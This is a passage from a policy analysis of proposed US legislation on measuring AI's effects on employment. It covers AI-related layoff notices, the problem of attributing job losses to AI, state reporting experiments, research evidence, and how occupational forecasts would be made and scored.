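- Before the layoff, Larkfield offered 20 of the staff a course on checking the model's quotes.

Larkfield could reach 25 percent by counting the fall in sales first. Without AI, a 30 percent fall in sales would have cut the office from 150 people to 105, a loss of 45 jobs. AI then made another 15 jobs unnecessary, which is a quarter of the 60 lost.

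But Larkfield could equally calculate AI's effect first. With AI, 90 people can do work that once took 105, so if sales had held steady, the office would have needed about 129 people, 21 fewer than before. The fall in sales would then explain the other 39 job losses, and AI's share would be about 36 percent. Larkfield could report either estimate in good faith, because nothing in the bill determines which to use. It might also conclude that a quarter is not "substantial" and leave AI out of the notice, unless DOL's guidance ruled that out.

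Rogers expects such variation even among honest employers, and argues that nobody could combine the results into a reliable national picture. She thinks DOL's guidance should tie the statements to standard lists of occupations and to O*NET, a federal database of the tasks and skills each occupation involves. This would make it clear which jobs had gone and let researchers check the notices against other records, but it would not settle whether Larkfield should write 25 or 36.

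Section 204 also doesn't require anyone to collect the notices. They would go to states and local governments as they do now, and someone in Washington would have to gather them before Congress could see a total. But the notices would come sooner than the Clarity Act's figures. Larkfield's would be out by 1 May, while the figures for the same layoffs might not appear until 29 August.

### Plant closings and other gaps

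Section 204 refers only to a "mass layoff". The WARN Act treats plant closings as a separate category, so the section as written would not require the new statements for them. An employer that closed an entire site because of AI would still have to give its workers 60 days' notice, but the notice would not need to mention AI.

This gap is larger than it sounds because the term "plant" isn't limited to factories. DOL's regulations define an operating unit as a distinct product, operation or work function at a site, which can include an office department. Four versions of a layoff at Larkfield, each caused by AI and affecting full-time staff, show the result.

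| Layoff within 30 days | Share of site's staff | WARN Act category | AI statements required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 claims clerks at a headquarters of 600 | 20% | Neither, so no notice | No |
| 60 sales staff at an office of 150 | 40% | Mass layoff | Yes, if AI was a substantial factor |
| All 150 sales staff, because the office closes | 100% | Plant closing | No |
| All 70 billing staff at the headquarters, because the department closes | 12% | Probably a plant closing | No |

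If software takes over everything a department does, the company may well close the department. AI's role is easiest to see in these cases, but section 204 would not cover them. The omission looks like an oversight, since none of the bill's stated purposes calls for it, and the sponsors could fix it by adding plant closings to the section.

The 120 claims clerks would go unreported for a different reason. They make up too small a share of the workforce at a big site. The Clarity Act would count them. Section 204 would also not cover layoffs at employers with fewer than 100 people, or jobs that companies eliminate by not replacing people who leave.

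### The same notices in the Great American AI Act

A version of section 204 also appears in a larger bill, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The draft incorporates several existing bipartisan AI bills, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Its layoff provision is very close to the PREPARE Act's. Fisher Phillips lists the same four statements, good-faith standard and 300 days for guidance. It mentions only mass layoffs, so the draft seems to have the same gap for plant closings. The draft would also create a research hub in DOL and update BLS and Census surveys.

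McGuireWoods notes that most of the draft concerns developers of the most advanced AI models and would not affect companies that merely use AI. Two exceptions are the layoff notices, which would apply to any employer that the WARN Act covers, and the protection for whistleblowers who report violations of federal law involving AI. A worker who won a retaliation case could get the job back and twice the lost pay, with interest.

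The layoff notices would depend on the fate of the rest of the draft, which is more contentious. The draft would block state laws on the development of AI for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would not block state laws on how employers use AI, so New York could keep asking about AI in its own layoff notices. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the draft at its release, and Fisher Phillips counts House Speaker Mike Johnson as an early supporter, but a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors released it for comment before formally introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Fisher Phillips suggested that it might gain ground in the next Congress.

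### What witnesses asked the Senate to change

At the Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July 2026, Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, complained that existing statistics "too often fail" to show how AI is changing tasks and how it affects workers' moves between jobs. Two of the four witnesses had detailed suggestions for better data.

Rogers thinks Washington undervalues records that the states already hold. Employers report each worker's earnings to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance. These wage records show who has a job and what it pays, in far more local detail than a federal survey can. Rogers asked the senators to have the hub connect to these records instead of building a parallel system, and to give states money to make their records comparable. States use different definitions and industry codes, and she thinks an order to share data would not fix that.

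Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked that employers add each worker's occupation to the wage records, so that researchers could see which jobs are growing or shrinking. She also wanted the government to link companies' survey answers about AI to their hiring and wages, and to promptly measure how many people are becoming self-employed, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*.

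The proposals for wage records fit together well and are probably the most valuable changes anyone suggested. If the records included occupations, the Census Bureau could follow claims clerks into their next jobs without asking employers to guess what AI had caused. The PREPARE Act allows small pilots of this kind with states, but only within the job-moves project, for which it bars new funding.

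Rogers also wanted the bill to specify how it would improve researchers' access to federal data, since slow approvals and inconsistent privacy reviews hold up research now. She asked for a standard questionnaire on how employers use and govern AI and which skills they need. Her center estimates AI exposure (the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up) for every county in Indiana, but it still does not know what employers there are doing with AI. She told the senators to treat the bill's funding figure for forecasts as a minimum.

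The other two witnesses worried about harm that is harder to count. Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce group EmployIndy, thought the greatest long-term risk was disruption to the career paths through which workers gain experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, warned that a company that automates the demanding parts of its jobs may stop producing its own future managers. Layoff notices would not reveal this harm, because it can happen without anyone losing a job. The new survey questions about tasks and skills might reveal it if the agencies ask them for long enough.

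## Can employers tell which job losses AI caused?

The number of jobs a company lost because of AI is the number it lost minus the number it would have lost without AI. Nobody can observe the second number, so it is always an estimate. Under the Clarity Act and the PREPARE Act's section on layoff notices, the employer would make that estimate. GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably, and most of the evidence since 2025 supports that doubt.

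### A layoff with two causes

Suppose Larkfield, the invented insurer, has 100 people who process new policies. Sales fall by half, which halves the work. In the same year, an AI system lets each person process twice as many policies. Larkfield now needs only 25 people and lays off the other 75. The table shows how many it would have needed in each situation.

| | Sales hold steady | Sales fall by half |
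|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 50 |
| With AI | 50 | 25 |

With the fall in sales, Larkfield kept 25 people. It would have kept 50 without AI, so AI caused 25 of the 75 job losses, or a third. The same test applied to the fall in sales also gives 25. Either AI or the fall in sales alone would have eliminated the remaining 25 jobs, so neither count includes them.

A manager could also reasonably answer 50, the number of original jobs the AI system could do. Comparing Larkfield with a world without AI gives a single answer, but that answer can change quickly. If sales recover, Larkfield will need 50 people, whereas without AI it would need 100. AI's effect will then have doubled to 50 jobs, even though Larkfield was hiring and laid off nobody during the recovery.

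Real managers don't have this table. They know they had 100 people and now have 25, but they have to guess the other figures. They would also have to guess whether, without AI, they would have bought other software or sent the work abroad. Even a manager with perfect figures could not say which 25 of the 75 people lost their jobs to AI.

Larkfield can also report only on its own staff. Suppose it uses its savings to cut prices, and a rival that uses no AI loses customers to it and lays off 40 people. AI would have caused those layoffs at least in part, but both companies would truthfully report no AI layoffs. The 40 jobs would go unreported, as may the jobs lost at Larkfield's outside call center. Kertai points out that companies that fail to adopt new technology may shed jobs too, and takes this as a reason not to single out AI, even though AI can contribute to those losses as well. Company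 reports would also miss jobs that AI helps support, since people who pay less for insurance can spend more elsewhere, and no employer would credit the resulting jobs to AI. Adding up every company's report would therefore not give the national effect, even if each report were correct.

### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role or hide it

Investors may take a layoff as good news if the employer says AI let it do the same work with fewer people, whereas blaming weak sales means admitting to a problem. Crediting AI with cuts made for other reasons is called "AI-washing". Zillman (2026) used the term in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*, which discussed why companies kept cutting jobs while profits rose.

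But employers have a reason not to blame AI when they explain layoffs to workers and the public. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells software for managing layoffs, sees "real reputational risk" in blaming a layoff on AI, according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

A single company can face both pressures. In early 2024 Carol Tomé, the chief executive of UPS, said that new technologies including AI had helped make possible the largest layoffs in the company's history. Machine learning, for example, let salespeople write proposals without help from pricing experts. A spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers (Fortune, 2024). Both statements might be true in a narrow sense, but it's hard to know how many job losses UPS would have attributed to AI on a government form.

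These pressures may not cancel out. A company probably says different things about AI to different audiences, so the number of job losses it attributes to AI could be very different on a state form than in a presentation to investors.

### New York's checkbox

New York has already tried asking employers. In March 2025, its labor department added a checkbox to the form that employers file under the state's WARN Act, which requires 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. Employers must mark the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and then name the technology.

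Over almost a year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. As of May 2026, still none had. Employers instead cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, sale of the business or relocation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

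HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI. Amazon's chief executive had written that generative AI would probably reduce the company's corporate workforce "in the next few years", according to the NYC Comptroller's *This Report Was Not AI-Generated*. That was a prediction, so it doesn't prove that Amazon filled in its forms wrongly.

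Still, it seems unlikely that AI contributed to none of New York's layoffs. Nationally, employers blamed AI for 4.7 percent of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 28,300 New York workers would have lost their jobs to AI, though New York's layoffs may differ from the national mix.

The form may be part of the problem. National Law Review notes that New York never changed the underlying law to match the question, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer it. They may also not know what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. The PREPARE Act would avoid some of this confusion by putting the duty in the law itself and requiring DOL to issue guidance, but it would not address employers' fear of bad publicity.

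Other states will soon provide further tests. Connecticut began requiring employers to address AI in their layoff notices in October 2026, according to Giella. California will require similar disclosures from July 2027, and its labor agency will publish quarterly statewide summaries. California's law covers mass layoffs, relocations and "terminations", which in state law means workplace closures, so it avoids the PREPARE Act's gap for plant closings. It leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

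If Governor Hochul signs New York's AI Labor Information Act, businesses with more than 50 employees may have to report to the state every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). That would include companies that never marked the checkbox, so their answers would help test whether the checkbox's count of zero is accurate.

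### Announced job cuts blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs, gives a very different picture. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The table combines the totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with the AI figures that Giella reported.

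| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Blamed on AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

The number of cuts blamed on AI rose by 160 percent, and AI's share of all cuts rose even faster because other cuts halved. Almost half of that drop came from government, which had announced roughly 300,000 cuts by this point in 2025 and 23,794 in 2026. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would be about 12 percent.

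Monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 15,341 cuts in March 2026, a quarter of that month's total, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). In November they blamed it for 20,992, or 28 percent. That was more than 16 times the October figure, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, so October's count must have been about 1,300 or less. AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month, but a few big announcements can cause a jump this large.

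Announced layoffs are also only plans, which companies may later change, and they can put years of future cuts into one month's count. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Most layoffs, however, never make the news. BLS recorded more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025, and the cuts that employers blamed on AI in November equal less than 1.5 percent of that number.

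The counts still show which employers blame AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the employers citing it in November included consumer products makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", as Giella reported. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month for all reasons, their highest total on record. A change like this could mean that AI is affecting new kinds of work, or that a new group of executives now considers it an acceptable explanation for cuts, and the counts can't distinguish the two.

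Goldman Sachs' *There are growing signs of weakness in the US job market* also looked at rising Challenger counts and WARN notices, and found no clear evidence that AI was the direct reason for most of the increase. Only a few S&P 500 companies had explicitly mentioned AI when discussing big layoffs.

National employment figures don't show whether AI caused job losses either. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Companies blamed market and economic conditions for a third of that month's announced cuts, more than they blamed on AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) adds that inflation had reached 3.8 percent in October. AI may have contributed to the weak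 month, but several other factors may have too.

### What researchers find without asking employers for a cause

Researchers can avoid the incentive problem by comparing workers or companies that AI affects more with those it affects less. The best-known American result comes from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford, who used payroll records from ADP and data on how people use Anthropic's AI models. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*. Employment among experienced workers in the same fields was fairly stable, PYMNTS reported.

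A relative decline of 16 percent does not mean that 16 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. Some of the gap could come from growth in the comparison group, and much of it from companies hiring fewer people.

A Danish study found much less of an effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted AI with those that had not, and could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent, according to Chicago Policy Review. Measuring adoption is an advantage over the Stanford approach, which infers AI's influence from the kind of work people do. But Danish employers may behave differently from American ones, and a survey of workers misses graduates who were never hired.

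The two results can both be true. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations made up 2 percent of the workforce, a 16 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3 percent. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in national figures, even though it would matter a great deal to people leaving college.

When Liya Palagashvili told the Senate hearing in July 2026 that the evidence did not yet show broad job losses from AI, she was relying on research of this kind. She cited these studies, among others, in her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce* (2026):

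- Kathryn Bonney and colleagues found that more than 95 percent of businesses using AI reported no change in total employment. About 44 percent used it to help workers with tasks, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones.
- Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, and tentative signs that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in those occupations.
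- Hyunjin Kim and colleagues ran a field experiment with startups, in which AI raised revenue and the number of tasks completed without reducing the startups' demand for labor.

The experiment is the only one of these that creates its own comparison with a world without AI, so it is the strongest evidence on causation. But startups are a poor guide to large insurers because they usually want to grow and have few staff to replace. The 95 percent figure comes from businesses' own answers, so it shares some of the problems of the Clarity Act's reports. Each business also counts once, however many people it employs, so a handful of very large companies among the other 5 percent could account for a lot of jobs.

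The newest of these studies came out in July 2026 and used data from earlier months. "Not yet" is a fair summary of the evidence, but AI has improved quickly since then, so the studies are a poor basis for a forecast.

### Slower hiring, not layoffs

Palagashvili told the senators that the data on young workers in fields exposed to AI was "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*. AI could still have caused the slower hiring, but job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Palagashvili also notes that young workers in less exposed groups have had a harder time, which suggests the wider economy explains part of the slowdown.

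Will Rinehart offered Congress's Joint Economic Committee another explanation. Rinehart thinks AI has changed how people look for jobs, in ways that make it harder for employers to match with inexperienced applicants. If that is right, AI could keep a graduate out of work without automating any part of the job, and an employer asked how many jobs AI had replaced would correctly answer none.

Slower hiring is a serious problem for bills built around layoffs. Suppose Larkfield normally hires 40 trainees a year to replace those who leave or are promoted, and this year it hires 10. It has laid off nobody, so it would send no notice under the PREPARE Act. The Clarity Act would do better because its count of unfilled posts could include the other 30. That count could not include any new trainee posts that Larkfield had planned to add.

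The cause of a drop in hiring is also harder to identify than the cause of a layoff. A layoff has a known date and affects specific people, and somebody usually had to justify it. But a company may hire fewer trainees because 12 managers each decided to wait a few months, without writing down why. The personnel department would have to come up with an explanation afterward to fill in the Clarity Act's form.

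Another reason some workers may be leaving payrolls is to work for themselves. Palagashvili found that applications to start businesses with no apparent plans to hire rose by 26.8 percent between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026 in sectors with high AI exposure, such as finance and professional services. They fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. She also found that the number of people working for themselves without employees rose by 20 percent between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten most exposed occupations, and barely changed in the ten least exposed.

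She cautions that this does not prove AI caused the change. But it complicates the Stanford result, because ADP's records would show a consultant who leaves a firm to work alone as a lost job. It also affects what Congress should count. AI may have let some of these people work without an employer, while others could not find one. Layoff reports and most current surveys would not distinguish between the two groups.

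### Better data on jobs instead of opinions about causes

In September 2025, two months before Hawley and Warner introduced the Clarity Act, more than 40 economists and policy experts wrote to the Secretary of Labor asking for better data on AI and jobs. The signers included four Nobel laureates and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, according to MacKenzie in *Economists to DOL*. Palagashvili signed, and so did Sam Manning, who later co-wrote the GovAI brief.

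The signers disagreed about AI's likely effects and what the government should do. Their requests were about statistics. They wanted DOL to enlarge the Current Population Survey and address its falling response rate, and they suggested adding questions about AI, entry-level work and training. The survey's sample last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025). The signers did not ask for employers to say which layoffs AI had caused.

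Sample size matters because the groups of greatest interest are small. Suppose a survey finds 120 young workers in an exposed occupation in one year and 101 two years later, a fall of 16 percent. The standard error of the difference between two independent counts is roughly the square root of their sum, here about 15, so a fall of 19 could easily be chance. With four times the sample, the counts would be about 480 and 403, and the fall of 77 would be more than twice the standard error of about 30.

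A bigger household survey would still provide little information about how employers were using AI. Linking business surveys to wage records, as Palagashvili proposes, would help. She suggests using the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program, which combines the states' wage records and lets researchers follow workers from one employer to the next.

With that link, researchers could compare companies without asking any of them why jobs were lost. For example, insurers using AI might go from 10,000 claims clerks to 8,000 over two years, while similar insurers without AI go from 10,000 to 9,500. If the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, AI caused about 1,500 of the first group's 2,000 job losses.

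That assumption may not hold, because insurers that adopt AI may already have been trying to cut costs. Some of the 500 jobs lost at the other insurers may also have gone because the AI users took their customers, in which case the comparison would understate the job losses AI caused. Researchers can test some of these possibilities, for example by checking whether employment in the two groups was already diverging before anyone adopted AI. They have no similar way to check a percentage that a manager wrote in a layoff notice.

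The comparison also needs data on occupations, which the linked records lack. An insurer that replaced 100 clerks with 100 engineers would appear unchanged. According to Beech, a growing number of states have started collecting job titles, hours or work locations in their wage records, so adding occupations looks practical. The records still leave out independent contractors, and researchers wait four to six months for the linked data.

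Measuring AI use is difficult too. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question from whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. Palagashvili told the senators that reported use then rose from 10 to 17 percent. Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent across sources. Even a researcher who linked one of these surveys to perfect wage records would have to decide what counted as an AI user.

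Humlum suggests getting part of the answer from AI companies. They already know how heavily their customers use their products, so the government could require them to disclose usage by industry and type of firm. Humlum told Chicago Policy Review that this would cost less than making every employer fill out forms. DOL's voluntary deals with OpenAI, Google and others might supply some of this information if the companies share enough detail.

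### The case for asking employers anyway

Humlum's own research relies on linked records, but he told Chicago Policy Review that employers' reports could serve as an "initial flag" that layoffs are happening. He said he would not want them to be the only measure of job losses, because AI is so prominent that people may blame it too readily.

The main advantage of employers' reports is speed. Under the Clarity Act, BLS would publish figures for April to June by 29 August. Linked wage records for the same months would arrive between about October and December, and a careful study would take longer. Having the earlier figures could matter if AI began to displace workers quickly.

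Employers also know things that no statistical agency does. Larkfield knows which AI system it bought, when it started using the system and which team shrank afterward. New York's form asks for the name of the technology, and researchers would learn where to look from a few dozen honest answers, even if the reported number of layoffs was wrong.

This argument is convincing as long as nobody treats the reports as a measurement. The swing in the Challenger counts between October and November makes it hard to believe that the errors stay constant enough for the trend to be reliable even if the level is not. New York's count of zero shows that the reports can also fail to give any warning.

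DOL could make the reports more useful by asking employers for facts as well as opinions. It could use the Clarity Act's catch-all clause to collect each employer's total headcount, hires and departures by occupation, and the date it began using each major AI system. Researchers could later compare those answers with wage records to judge how far to trust employers' statements about whether AI caused job losses.

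## The AI Workforce PREPARE Act: forecasting employment by occupation

About a third of the PREPARE Act's money, $18 million, would pay for forecasts of employment in occupations that AI may change. BLS already projects employment every year, but it gives a single number for a date ten years away and assumes that technology will advance at roughly its past pace. The bill would add shorter-term forecasts, given as ranges, and require DOL to publish how accurate they turned out to be.

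### How BLS projects employment now

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to occupations, according to *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook. Analysts first project how many people will be working or looking for work. They then estimate the size of the economy and what people, companies and governments will buy. Next, they estimate how much each industry must produce and how many workers it will need. Finally, they divide each industry's workers among about 800 occupations.

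BLS makes many of its judgments about AI in that last step. Suppose insurers employ 1 million people and 10 percent of them are claims clerks. If BLS expects the industry to grow to 1.1 million people and AI to cut the clerks' share to 8 percent, it will project 88,000 clerks, down from 100,000.

BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections and does not try to predict recessions. According to its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, it makes no short-term projections and none for intermediate years. Most states produce their own short-term projections.

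### How accurate the projections have been

For 2014 to 2024, BLS correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. BLS did worse on the size of the change, projecting average growth of 6.5 percent when the actual figure was 12.9 percent.

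BLS also compares its projections with those of a naive model, which assumes that every occupation keeps its current share of total employment. The errors in the projected shares, added up across all detailed occupations, were 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model. BLS's total error was only about 7 percent smaller.

An earlier set of projections, for 2008 to 2018, did worse. BLS made it during a recession and was right only 52 percent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy.

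New technology causes some of the largest forecasting errors. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the overall change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. BLS projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553 percent.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two older cases. BLS correctly expected digital cameras to eliminate jobs in photo processing, but it projected a decline of 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, and employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS left driverless trucks out of its projections because it judged them too uncertain. The number of truck drivers kept growing, so reacting to every promising technology would have produced errors too.

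### How BLS treats AI

BLS adjusts its projections for a new technology only when it finds convincing evidence of a change, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Machovec and colleagues at BLS acknowledge that the agency's methods are "not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change".

In its latest *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100, or 4 percent, between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. It expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 percent over the same period, partly because companies will need people to develop and use AI. The office group includes customer service representatives, whose numbers fell by 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025, as the Daily Herald reported from BLS survey data. Given that drop, a 4 percent decline over a decade looks like a cautious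 projection, although one year in one occupation doesn't refute a ten-year projection for a whole group.

The projections combine the effects of every technology and many other changes, so nobody can isolate AI's share. In August 2026 BLS added a separate ranking of occupations by AI exposure, in four categories from low to very high. Three of the ranking's five sources cover only what AI could do by mid-2023 at the latest, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. The other two draw on data about how people have used Anthropic's and Microsoft's AI systems.

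BLS warns that these categories are not job forecasts. For example, it puts personal financial advisors in the top category, but it projected that their employment would grow by 17.1 percent from 2023 to 2033 because an aging population would want more advice.

### What section 301 would add

DOL would have 240 days after enactment to list at least 15 occupations that deserve closer analysis, and would update the list at least every two years. The occupations would be narrow, such as paralegals rather than legal workers in general. DOL would have to consider how much it expects AI to change each occupation, how many people work in it, and whether a forecast would inform decisions such as who gets training grants.

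BLS, or another body the Secretary chose, would forecast what employment in each occupation would be two, four and eight years after the report. The first forecasts would be due six months after the list, with new ones at least once a year.

Each forecast would be a prediction interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The bill's standard range runs from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that employment will fall within the range, a 20 percent chance that it will fall below, and a 20 percent chance that it will fall above. Fifteen occupations with three forecasts each make 45 forecasts, so about 27 of the ranges should contain the outcome. If all 45 did, the ranges would almost certainly have been too wide.

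A count somewhat above or below 27 would prove little. Even if the 45 outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be √(45 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.3, so anything from 21 to 33 would be unremarkable. The outcomes would also be correlated, because if AI improved faster than the forecaster expected, employment might fall below the forecast range in a dozen occupations at once. It would therefore take several years of results to tell whether a forecaster was bad or just unlucky.

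The forecasts would cover total employment, whatever caused it to change. If BLS correctly forecast a 20 percent drop in the number of claims adjusters, Congress still would not know how many adjusters had lost their jobs to AI. Even accurate forecasts would therefore not resolve GovAI's doubt about predicting which workers AI will displace. Forecasts of employment under a stated condition, such as AI being able to settle most claims unaided by 2029, would be more useful for planning. The bill allows these but does not require them.

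### Scoring the forecasts

Counting hits is a poor way to judge forecasts because forecasters can easily cheat. A forecaster publishing 15 ranges could make nine absurdly wide and six absurdly narrow, and hit exactly 60 percent without knowing anything about the occupations.

The bill therefore requires "a proper scoring rule". A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. The bill does not name a rule, in the text archived by AGORA, but a common one for ranges is the interval score, for which lower is better:

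score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

Here α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside the range. For the bill's standard range, α is 0.4, so each job by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 5 to the score. An outcome inside the range adds nothing.

Suppose BLS forecasts between 900,000 and 1,100,000 jobs in an occupation and the actual number is 850,000. The range is 200,000 wide and misses by 50,000, so the score is 200,000 + 5 × 50,000 = 450,000. The table compares this forecast with a more cautious one.

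| Outcome | Score for 900,000–1,100,000 | Score for 800,000–1,200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 jobs | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 850,000 jobs | 450,000 | 400,000 |
| 700,000 jobs | 1,200,000 | 900,000 |

The narrow range scores better if it contains the outcome, and the wide one scores better if employment falls a long way. Forecasters can expect the best score when they report what they believe. Lowering the bottom of a range by one job always adds 1 to the width, but it cuts the penalty by 5 if the outcome is below the range. The change is worthwhile only if the chance of such an outcome is more than one in five, so the bottom should be at the forecaster's true 20th percentile. By the same reasoning, the top should be at the 80th.

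The choice of scoring rule would still affect the results. If DOL added up interval scores measured in jobs, the largest occupations would dominate the total. Missing the range by 5 percent of employment would add 750,000 to the score in an occupation of 3 million people, but only 7,500 in one of 30,000. Scoring percentage changes would avoid this. DOL should announce its rule before the first forecasts, because the bill would let it choose one after seeing the outcomes.

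DOL would also have to compare each forecast with at least one benchmark, such as an extension of past trends or a language model's forecast. This is a good test because BLS has only narrowly beaten its naive model. If a language model did as well for a few dollars, Congress would have reason to ask whether its $18 million was well spent. However, the forecaster would choose its own benchmarks and could pick ones that are easy to beat.

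DOL would have 120 days after the release of the official employment data to publish each score. The bill would end the forecasts five years after enactment and the scoring after ten. If DOL took all the time the bill allows, it would publish four yearly reports, with forecast periods ending as follows.

| Report | Published | Two-year forecasts end | Four-year forecasts end | Eight-year forecasts end |
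|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 14 | Month 38 | Month 62 | Month 110 |
| Second | Month 26 | Month 50 | Month 74 | Month 122 |
| Third | Month 38 | Month 62 | Month 86 | Month 134 |
| Fourth | Month 50 | Month 74 | Month 98 | Month 146 |

DOL's duty to score forecasts would end in month 120, so it would never have to score the eight-year forecasts in the last three reports. DOL would also have to publish a review of the whole program by month 48, when it could have scored only the two-year forecasts in the first report. With 15 occupations, that would be 15 forecasts, too few to judge whether the program should continue. Extending the scoring by three years would cheaply cover the eight-year forecasts that would otherwise be missed.

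### Recessions and other shocks

The ranges would have to exclude the effects of future "acute shocks" unrelated to AI's economic impact, including recessions, wars and pandemics, to avoid blaming forecasters for failing to predict a war, for example. If a shock distorted the results, DOL would have to try to adjust the scores and explain how it did so.

In the earlier example, the outcome was 850,000 jobs. If there was a recession and DOL decides that it reduced the occupation's employment by 60,000, the adjusted outcome is 910,000, which is inside the range, and the score improves from 450,000 to 200,000. If DOL decides the reduction was 40,000, the adjusted outcome is 890,000 and the score is 250,000. Somebody has to estimate how many people the occupation would have employed without the recession, which is as hard as estimating how many a company would have employed without AI. DOL would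 also be adjusting the scores of a forecaster that it chose and that might well be one of its own agencies.

The causes may also be impossible to separate. A company that has put off automating its claims department may do so in a recession, when it needs to save money. A collapse in AI investment could also cause a recession, and it is unclear whether the bill would treat such a recession as unrelated to AI.

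BLS had this problem with its 2010–2020 projections, which it never evaluated because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data, according to its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. Under the bill, DOL could reduce disputes by publishing every score both with and without the adjustment.

### A prize for measuring what AI can automate

Forecasters need to know roughly what AI will be able to do. Section 201 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, start at least one prize competition within 270 days. Entrants would develop benchmarks, or repeatable tests, that measure how well AI can automate tasks or occupations or help people with them. The institute could divide the competition by occupation. It would consider how many workers a test was relevant to and how easily those workers could find other jobs. It could also award grants to build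 and maintain the tests.

As far as practicable, the institute would have to avoid two common faults in AI tests: questions that a model may have seen during training, and tasks so easy that every good model soon gets the top score.

Test scores can rise quickly. On an existing test, the Remote Labor Index, the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The test gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often human reviewers judge that a reasonable client would accept the result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

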